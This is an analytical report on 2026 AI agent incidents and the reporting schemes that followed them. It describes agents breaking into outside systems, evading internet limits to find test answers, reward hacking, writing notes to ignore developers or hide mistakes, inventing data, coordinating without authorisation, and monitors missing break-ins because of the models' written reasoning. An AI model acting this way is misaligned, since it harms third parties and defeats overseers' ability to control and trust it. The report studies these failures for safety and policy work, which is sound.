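Anthropic's newest models do much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises, but Mythos 5 was by far the worst model on the first test, so almost any model would be an improvement. The results for the Opus line are less reassuring. Attempts to cross the boundary in the second test fell with every version, from 56% to 15%, while severely harmful actions in the first test rose from 21% to 31%. With what appear to be 150 runs per model, the rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. A developer that had kept only the second test would conclude that the fault was disappearing.

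None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. On its own, this could mean that the test is too weak to provoke an attack. But Anthropic also ran the test on a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. Every test made from an incident needs a control like this to show that it can still provoke the fault.

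The percentages do not estimate how often these models would do harm in real use. An automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A model could therefore fail the test yet behave well in real use, or pass a later version of the test only because the developer had trained it on something similar.

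OpenAI never intended to release its research model, so a policy of testing models before release might not have covered it. OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations throughout a model's life, including on models it uses only internally or to train other models.

### How a better average can hide a returning fault

An overall score can improve while some things that used to work stop working. The negative flip rate measures this. It is the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a developer runs both versions on 1,000 cases:

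| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 80% to 85%, but 40 old successes now fail, so the negative flip rate is

$$\frac{40}{1{,}000} = 4\%$$

The score rose five points because the update repaired 9% of cases and broke 4%. A user who depends on one of the 40 broken cases gets a worse product. If one of them is the test that the developer wrote after an incident, the incident may recur, and a release note announcing an 85% score would not reveal that risk.

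If two identical versions each get a case right 90% of the time, independently, random variation alone will make 9% of such cases look like negative flips ($0.9 \times 0.1$). Engineers should first run the old version against itself to see how many flips arise by chance, and repeat the important cases many times. Calculating the negative flip rate requires results for each case. Anthropic's charts of the three scenarios give only one percentage per model, so an outsider can't tell whether Opus 5 fails in the same situations as Opus 4.7 or in new ones.

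### Why rare failures pass the tests before a release

A test can reveal a negative flip only if the failure occurs during it. In July, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a pre-release test of 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of showing such a failure, the same as a random sample of 1,000 transcripts.

Now suppose that the developer wants evidence that the next version fails less often than this. For 95% confidence, as when reproducing a rare failure, it needs enough clean runs $n$ that $(1-p)^n \leq 0.05$, where $p$ is the old failure rate. This gives

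$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} \approx 70{,}500$$

Each of the runs behind these incidents took at least 10 hours of active work. At 10 hours per run, a developer would need more than 1,300 agents working continuously to finish within the 22 days between launches. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July, so a large developer could do this for one kind of failure, but not for every kind. It would also still have to check the transcripts.

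The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that they represent the conditions in which the next version will work, but neither assumption holds here. Four of the six bad runs came from the same exercise and hit the same company, so it may be fairer to count three events, which doubles the requirement to about 141,000 clean runs. BTW Media objects to reading the figures as a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, benchmark, configuration, date and opportunity to reach the internet.

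This objection is right, and Anthropic's later search illustrates it. That search covered roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended with seven bad runs in four incidents, a rate of one in 69 million. The rate fell 3,000-fold in a few weeks because Anthropic had added a huge number of runs, in many of which nothing similar could have happened, not because the models had become that much safer.

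Failures that cluster under particular conditions can also be easier to find, because a few runs under those conditions can reveal them. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, so two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Anthropic's pre-launch tests missed it because they never included an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its scope. Another 70,000 runs of those tests might not have helped, and Anthropic learned which conditions to test only after an incident.

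### Searching new transcripts for the old pattern

Since no set of tests covers all conditions, developers also have to look for the fault in what their models do. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then read those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding known cases is a sensible check on a search, although four is a small number.

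Searching for a pattern of behaviour is harder than searching for a web address. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, a model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning in the transcripts led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

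However, removing the reasoning does not always work. The monitor caught the break-in by Anthropic's internal research model only because the model wrote that it had done harm. The actions alone did not trigger a flag. A search for repeated failures should probably cover each transcript both with and without the reasoning. A new version may also explain itself differently from the old one, so a monitor tuned on the old model's phrases could show an improvement when only the style has changed.

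Customers can do a smaller version of this with their own logs. TechRadar advises companies to replay an incident against their monitoring before they switch an agent back on, and not to rely on the vendor's word that a new model has fixed the fault. The water company, for example, would run the recorded pump-setting change through its alarms and check that one goes off.

### The causes that developers found

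The table compares the conditions that contributed to three of the 2026 incidents, to help readers judge whether the same failure was repeated.

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, four break-ins | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Many tasks that no model had ever solved | Targets that the model could not reach or get the answer from | A search tool that returned unrelated results |
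| Limit on internet access | Agents found unknown software flaws | Left open by mistake | Agent found a gap in the filtering |
| Training | Rewarded some cheating | No single cause found | Penalised the behaviour |
| Other agents | Hundreds cooperated | None | None reported |
| Warning | Early signs missed | None until a later search | Alert, then a slow stop |

The three cases in the first row have the most in common. In each, an agent could not make progress by the intended route and looked for another. In the earliest Anthropic case, from January, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times before the run ended.

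Unclear instructions are another possible link. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. According to OpenAI, agents took two unsanctioned actions when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol with open internet access, and the institute named the lack of explicit rules on internet use as a possible contributing cause. But OpenAI's own agents in July had an instruction to use only the intended flaw, so better instructions would not have been enough.

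OpenAI has fairly direct evidence that training contributed. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This fits OpenAI's review, which found that probing rose during training. The review also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

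Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. The company found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2–4% of training episodes. If training were rewarding them, one would expect them to become more common as it went on, but they did not. Anthropic still suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models cross boundaries more than others. The attack by the variant trained to reward hack supports this, but it shows only that such training can produce the behaviour, not that it did so in Mythos 5.

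### A fault that went away and came back

Anthropic's measurements of biased reasoning include something close to a textbook regression. It put models through 12 scenarios, five times each, and scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Claude Mythos Preview had a median score of 1, its successor Mythos 5 had 4, and Mythos 5.1 was back at 1. (Older Opus and Sonnet models mostly scored between 5 and 7.)

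A choice Anthropic made before the launch is part of the explanation. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks it could not legitimately complete, and rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was not trained on these tasks, and its training also discouraged unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which staff found much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs.

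Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from the middle of training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-4o a year earlier, when it gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts. In both cases, staff had a hint of the problem before the launch, but it was too weak to outweigh evidence that people liked the product.

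OpenAI had a regression in a model built for long tasks. According to Enterprise DNA, earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a limit, but this one kept trying and published work on a public code site. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that it also tried to retrieve private solutions from an evaluation system. OpenAI paused the model's deployment, wrote new tests based on the failure, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since each step may look harmless on its own.

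### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI saw an agent search for hidden answers again in September, after it had published its account of the Hugging Face attack and begun to tighten its controls. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report at length. The agent, which was in training, had to identify facts about the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it guessed that the question came from a published test and looked for the answer in a copy of that test. It then found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot, most of which included clues from its task.

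As in July, an agent got stuck, worked out which test it was taking, looked for the answers, and got past a limit on internet access. The outcome was different, and there is no sign that this agent broke into anyone's systems. The route was also different, so a check for the specific flaws from July would have found nothing.

OpenAI's new monitoring worked better than the company's response. An alert reached a human reviewer, so the detection lag was presumably short. But the run should have stopped automatically and didn't. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and they stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August plan had allowed 30 minutes for the most severe alerts, but it is unclear whether this was one of them.

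The obvious lesson of July was to stop rewarding loopholes, and in this case the training already penalised the behaviour. That does not necessarily mean the fix had failed. A penalty works only after the model has misbehaved, so some such events are expected during training, and a finished model might have behaved better. OpenAI still said it would not resume training this model, and it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked that the gap was closed.

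Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expects to need more. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If so, the next model still had the same tendency, but this time tests found it before release.

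### Recurrence, better detection or more agents

A run of similar reports does not prove that models fail more often. The number of incidents that a developer discovers is roughly

$$D = n \times p \times d$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $p$ the chance of a failure in each run, and $d$ the share of failures that someone notices. If a company triples its runs and goes from noticing 20% of failures to noticing 60%, it will discover nine times as many incidents even if its models have not changed at all.

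Better detection explains much of the wave of disclosures between July and October 2026, since many of the events were already months old when developers started looking. The increase in the number of agents must also have contributed, but no developer has published the counts needed to tell how much.

There is also good evidence that the same failure recurred. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely paralleled the build-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, though unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. These were two separate events, so better detection does not explain the recurrence. A post-mortem of the first might have helped the people who saw the warning signs of the second.

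Only comparisons that keep the method of detection fixed can show whether the failure rate $p$ is rising. OpenAI searched its training run with a fixed method and found that the behaviour became more common as training progressed. Anthropic ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that the rate fell on one test and showed no clear trend on the other. These results are compatible, because a tendency can grow within one training run and still be weaker in the next model if the developer changes the training in between.

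Models from both companies seem to share a tendency to work around obstacles that block a task, and this tendency seems to have persisted through several versions. It probably isn't getting steadily worse, since Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 do better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's measures. To settle the matter, developers would have to publish the number of runs searched and the monitor version used with each incident count. They would also have to rerun each new monitor on old transcripts.

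## New reporting schemes and the dispute over them, September to December 2026

Nobody required developers to publish such figures, and few laws required them to report a failure that had hurt no one. In September and October 2026, OpenAI, a White House task force and three federal agencies each announced a way of reporting such failures. None of these schemes has clear legal force. The think tank GovAI called for reporting laws in recommendations it published two days after OpenAI's announcement.

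### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI's framework came out of a case the company had decided not to disclose. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had followed its usual security process after the Hugging Face attack. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it regarded the wiki case as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), similar to examples it had already shared. After Reuters revealed the case in early September, OpenAI promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

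The company published the framework on 16 September. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development through deployment. An event qualifies even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This is a much lower reporting threshold than any of the laws set.

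Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days.
- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
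- It takes longer over a case that needs a larger investigation, which will usually be a complex one involving third parties.

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

Twelve business days is 16 to 18 calendar days, close to California's 15. But if the count starts only when staff choose a track, they could take any amount of time to choose. The company also decides whether an event qualifies and what to write about it, and an employee's appeal stays inside the company.

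The slowest track covers the cases where outsiders are most likely to need information. OpenAI has good reason to delay publishing details of a flaw in someone else's system, because attackers could use them before the owner has fixed it. But the problem in Australia was a delay in privately notifying the owner, which this reason does not justify.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework:

- An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found them in 27 summaries.
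- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model looked for leaked access keys in public code and, when it could not get the information it needed, made up earnings figures.
- Models uploaded files to public websites on two occasions, in October 2025 and January 2026, to obtain citations or image-search results.
- Models exchanged requests and answers through an internal software repository while in supposedly separate training runs.
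- A group of agents shared a workbook through public websites in April 2026, despite instructions to use only local files.

In the first case, an investigator who had only the end of the transcript could easily mistake an instruction the agent had written to itself for one planted by an attacker. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there, so an instruction can remain after the text that explains where it came from is gone.

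The earliest case was about 11 months old when OpenAI disclosed it. The company said that the six cases were not a complete account and did not show how often models misbehave, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story. The cases are useful to other developers as examples of what to look for. The first real test of the framework will be whether OpenAI discloses a case that embarrasses it and that no outsider has found.

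### The White House demand

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded in October to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications. It said that when an incident involves a developer's model, the developer "must" disclose it "immediately" and quickly repair any harm. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The task force first met formally on 15 October. According to Hoefer, it asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

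"Must" suggests a legal duty, but Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. Until the process specifies what counts as an incident and who receives the report, a developer cannot easily tell whether it has complied. "Immediately" also needs a starting point. Officials will receive many false alarms if it means immediately after the first suspicion, but if it means after an investigation ends, the Medicare notice might have counted as immediate.

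OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. Its knowledge of its own systems would help the officials designing the process, but OpenAI also has an interest in where the reporting threshold is set.

### The ten federal practices

The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that work with highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

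The agencies define two kinds of event, according to the National Law Review. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set for the task or for keeping humans in charge. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

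Anthropic and Microsoft had asked for a definition like this. Both told NIST that existing cybersecurity definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The case of the invented water company's agent would fit the new definition, and a blocked change to the pump setting could be a near miss. The word "implicit" matters for the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because its instructions did not mention forms but its operator plainly did not want it to contact the police about a murder.

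"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent deletes files because of text an attacker planted on a web page, this is not a control incident. The distinction is sensible because the two problems need different fixes. But investigators may not know at first where an instruction came from, so they should not have to determine this in an early report.

#### Evidence and root cause

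Under the federal practices, organisations should preserve the model's weights, its intermediate checkpoints, the environment it was working in, network logs and the actions that safeguards rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Logs should be time-stamped and tamper-resistant, and allow investigators to reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned. Investigators could also rerun the failed version after its successor had launched. The EU's Code of Practice calls for years of records but not for a working copy of the failed version.

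People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. METR would have benefited from this in August, when it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents, some of which ran on the same model.

The National Law Review warns that preserving all this may conflict with companies' deletion schedules and with privacy rules. An agent's records can include any personal data it has read. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict access to the records as soon as someone suspects an incident, then delete any that prove irrelevant once the investigation is over. This works only if the records still exist when the incident is suspected, so the normal retention period needs to be longer than the time it typically takes to detect an incident.

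The agencies also want organisations to find the root cause, not only close the flaw that the agent used, according to the Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). OpenAI's experience in July supports this. After it closed one weakness, agents found another within two days. Investigators should also check whether similar agents took part or the same controls failed elsewhere.

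#### Conditions for restarting

Before agents resume work, the organisation should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the weights, code and settings
- fix or report any vulnerability that the agents exploited
- check that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
- document the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepare a report on the incident

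A replay is a useful minimum, but it tests only the route the agents took last time. In July, OpenAI's rebuilt service might have passed a replay of the first failure. The conditions also concern containment more than cause, so a developer could meet all of them without knowing why its agents misbehaved, and then restart the same model inside stronger limits. This may be unavoidable if finding the cause takes months. But under the same practices, operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, so containment alone is not very reassuring.

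If the incident happened during training, recovery must not make the behaviour worse or harder to detect. If engineers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The number of flags would fall in both cases, so engineers need to measure the behaviour in a second way that is not used in training.

#### Reports

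The agencies recommend that organisations notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, even if only as a stepping stone to the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the staff responding there. After making any legally required reports, organisations should voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, explaining the unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to systems. The agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

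The table compares the new schemes.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour, even without harm | The public | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | OpenAI investigates and publishes |
| White House task force | Incidents involving a developer's models | Federal officials, by a process still to be designed in October | "Immediately" | The developer remedies any harm |
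| Federal practices | Compromise or exploitation of someone's systems | The affected parties | None in days | Shared timelines and transcripts |
| Federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | NIST and the NSA | None in days | Agencies can compare failures |
| Federal practices | Incidents suitable for disclosure | The public | "As early as feasible" | Others can learn from the account |

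The practices may gain some legal force anyway. The National Law Review predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

### What NIST plans next

NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the agency's May workshop and its plans. According to MeriTalk, NIST intends to update its main guide to incident response, by Nelson and colleagues. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and "a possible Part B" on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The two parts roughly match Raunak and Cihon's two proposed classes. Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 would belong in Part B, which is less certain to be written.

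The agency also plans to study what logs should record about a model's life cycle and origins, and to set up a community of interest where organisations can share lessons. The plans have no deadlines. Workshop participants asked for common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A common format with a required version field would make it much easier to match reports of the same fault.

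### The EU inquiry and the Australian response

When European officials gained enforcement powers on 2 August, they already had some information about OpenAI's and Anthropic's July incidents. Both companies had told the Commission before going public, officials said in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In one set, it asked developers of leading models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

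Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Euronews calls this an investigation of both companies. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has confirmed the requests but not which companies received them.

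A request for information is an early step. It must state its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

Many lawyers think the Act's exemption for research and testing covers both companies' incidents. But a Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes more sense as policy, since an escaped agent can do the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a court would have to decide whether a test counts as one when an agent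 escapes from it by accident.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident. Fischer and Presta say it arguably was not, because it led to none of the four outcomes the Act lists. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI has followed no obvious rule in deciding which incidents to report. It notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, and the Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report after the wiki case. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law does not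 make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

OpenAI also kept quiet about the wiki, but outside researchers and journalists published the story, and the company then faced questions about both the incident and its silence. A developer might conclude from the inquiry that volunteering documents only leads to more questions, but keeping quiet may not prevent them either.

The Australian government conducted a forensic investigation of the Medicare incident and then publicised it, which led OpenAI to apologise within four days. Publicity appears to have changed OpenAI's stated policy faster than regulation did. But publicity works only after a government has heard about an incident, and a smaller organisation could not count on the same attention.

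### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's GovAI paper, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, let outsiders investigate them or share what they learn. California officials said even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The EU received notice of the attack but does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

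GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide a reason for each:

1. **Include near misses.** Agents were already using an unauthorised message board weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, when there was still time to act.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** Most of the agent incidents disclosed between July and October began there, and some involved models that no customer had ever used.
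3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** METR discovered that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete, and later that agents had faked command results.
4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.** Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model behind them.
5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later only because it still had the transcripts.
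6. **Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports.** Australia waited about 26 days for OpenAI to finish investigating.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.** xAI promised better checks on Grok's instructions in May 2025, and two months later old instructions got past them.

The federal practices already recommend much of this, including reporting near misses and preserving evidence. The main dispute is whether to make it compulsory.

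### Too many reports

Critics' most practical objection is that agencies would receive more reports than they could read. An agency could easily handle the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October, or even the 80 or more that the TechRadar article estimates. A duty to report near misses could produce far more. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in 2–4% of training episodes. If each counted as a near miss, a million episodes would produce 20,000 to 40,000 reports, most of them about the same few patterns.

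A better filter might follow the US rule for medical devices, which covers a harmless malfunction only if a repeat would be dangerous. An AI law could require a report of any failure that would probably have led to an intrusion into someone's systems or serious harm if one safeguard had not worked or one circumstance had been different. The federal definition of a near miss is close to this, but people could easily disagree about what is "reasonably foreseeable".

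Developers could report the remaining near misses as totals, perhaps every three months. Each total would need the number of runs searched and the version of the monitor. The developer would still decide how to sort the cases, so the agency could pick some at random and ask for the full records. If one near miss in 100 were of an unfamiliar kind, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one:

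$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

For a kind that made up one in 10,000, the chance would be only 3%, so staff would need to flag unusual cases individually, as OpenAI's framework allows. The volume of near misses is a good reason not to require a separate report on each one, but with these additions a scheme could still cover them.

### Legal exposure and safe harbours

It is unclear how much legal risk a candid report carries. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, a requirement that is hard to apply when an agent acts by itself. They think companies are mostly not responsible when their agents break into other systems. Civil claims are still possible, as the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows.

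Uncertainty alone may make companies cautious. The National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but following it could make a post-mortem harder to share with competitors, regulators or the people affected.

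*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggested a kind of bond, which developers would pay at the start and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. The bond's advantage is that it rewards reporting without weakening anyone's right to sue.

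Critics of a safe harbour can reasonably object that a developer might report everything quickly to avoid liability for its own negligence. Aviation limits this risk by keeping its immunity rule narrow. An AI safe harbour could bar courts from using the report as evidence but still let them use the victim's logs and other evidence. It should also lapse if the developer leaves out something important. Under that rule, Cruise would have lost its protection because its first crash reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

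Aviation also differs in that immunity mainly protects individuals, such as pilots who risk losing their licences. An AI developer is usually a large company that can afford to defend itself. Engineers who fear dismissal may need protection more than their employers do, and a promise about the company's liability would not protect them.

GovAI's idea of a pilot seems right. It could sensibly start with near misses, where nobody has been hurt and so nobody would lose a claim. If developers still reported very few, lawmakers would learn that liability was not the main obstacle.

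Two-stage reports also reduce the legal risk. If the first notice covers only events, a plaintiff can learn little from it that is not already in the logs, and the developer does not have to speculate about its own fault within days. The full explanation is more sensitive and could have stronger protection.

### Trade secrets

Developers worry that reports will reveal how they train and test their models. California and the EU already keep reports confidential, so this concern is a better argument against publication than against reporting. Unfixed security flaws are also a good reason to delay publication, but only until the owner fixes them.

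Other developers rarely need an incident's confidential details. They can learn from the Hugging Face attack that it is dangerous to combine impossible tasks with a shared channel between agents, without seeing OpenAI's training data. METR's report was useful even though OpenAI could remove non-public information from it.

But confidentiality can easily go too far, as it does when NHTSA's public crash data leave out the software version. An AI authority should at least receive the exact version, and it could publish a code that links reports about the same version without revealing its details.

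### Whether companies would look less

A reporting duty that starts with discovery could discourage companies from searching their records. Suppose a search costs $s$ and has a chance $p$ of finding an incident, which then costs $r$ to report. If the company does not search, an outsider may reveal the incident with probability $o$, at a cost $k$ to the company. Searching is cheaper when $s + pr < pok$, or

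$$ok > r + \frac{s}{p}$$

As an invented example, let the costs in millions of dollars be $s=1$, $r=4$ and $k=20$, and let $p=0.5$ and $o=0.2$. The left side is 4 and the right side is 6, so the company saves money by not looking. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to 1 would reduce the right side to 3 and make the search worthwhile. Better ways of identifying agents would also make it worthwhile if they raised the chance of outside discovery to 0.5, because the left side would then be 10. This is an argument for combining GovAI's fourth and sixth recommendations.

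The calculation leaves out the benefit to a company of finding a fault in its own model, which can be large. Anthropic searched its test runs in July without an order from any authority, though only after OpenAI's disclosure. Instead of relying on incentives, a law could require regular searches, and a company that skipped them would be in breach even if nobody found an incident. Inspectors could check whether a search took place much more easily than whether staff had failed to report something they found.

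### Who should investigate

Developers would probably find independent investigation the most intrusive of the recommendations. The federal practices recommend working with independent auditors, and six companies agreed to controls and audits in the September White House accord. But an audit checks whether a company's procedures work in general, and may not explain a particular incident.

Outside investigators need access to confidential models, and stolen weights could do more harm than the original incident. Investigators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did. Capacity is also a concern, because spending six days on site for each of the 30 disclosed cases would have taken 180 days, in a period with roughly 88 working days. Two teams could have managed the site work, not counting the time needed to write reports, and most of the cases were too minor to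 need a full investigation. A proper root-cause inquiry would take longer than METR's visits, but far fewer inquiries would be needed.

Who chooses the investigators matters more. OpenAI invited METR, which had to consider whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. Investigators would not have to worry about this if an authority appointed them and could require developers to give them access. An obvious trigger for such an investigation would be any incident in which an agent broke into an outside party's systems, or a near miss that the authority considered equally serious.

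### People and companies the schemes leave out

The new schemes mostly concern developers. TechRadar's contributor objects that none of the organisations affected by the 2026 incidents was training or testing an agent at the time, so the federal practices were not written for them. The practices include notifying affected parties and helping their responders, but they are voluntary for developers, so affected parties have no right to a notice. A developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so the affected organisation has to revoke the rest and check whether the agent left anything behind.

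Companies that use other developers' models have a related problem, because a complete account of an incident needs records from both the company and the developer. The developer can see what an agent said and which commands it gave, while the customer's systems record what those commands did. In the invented case, the water company knows that the pump setting changed, and the developer knows why the agent changed it. Participants at the NIST workshop wanted contracts to specify when vendors must report an incident and who is responsible for what, according to ExecutiveGov. A large bank could probably negotiate such a clause, but a small water company might have to accept the developer's standard terms.

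The new schemes do even less for ordinary users unless the model has acted as an agent. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users did not break into anything or escape anyone's control, so it would not have counted as a control incident. It probably would not have qualified under OpenAI's framework either, although about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.
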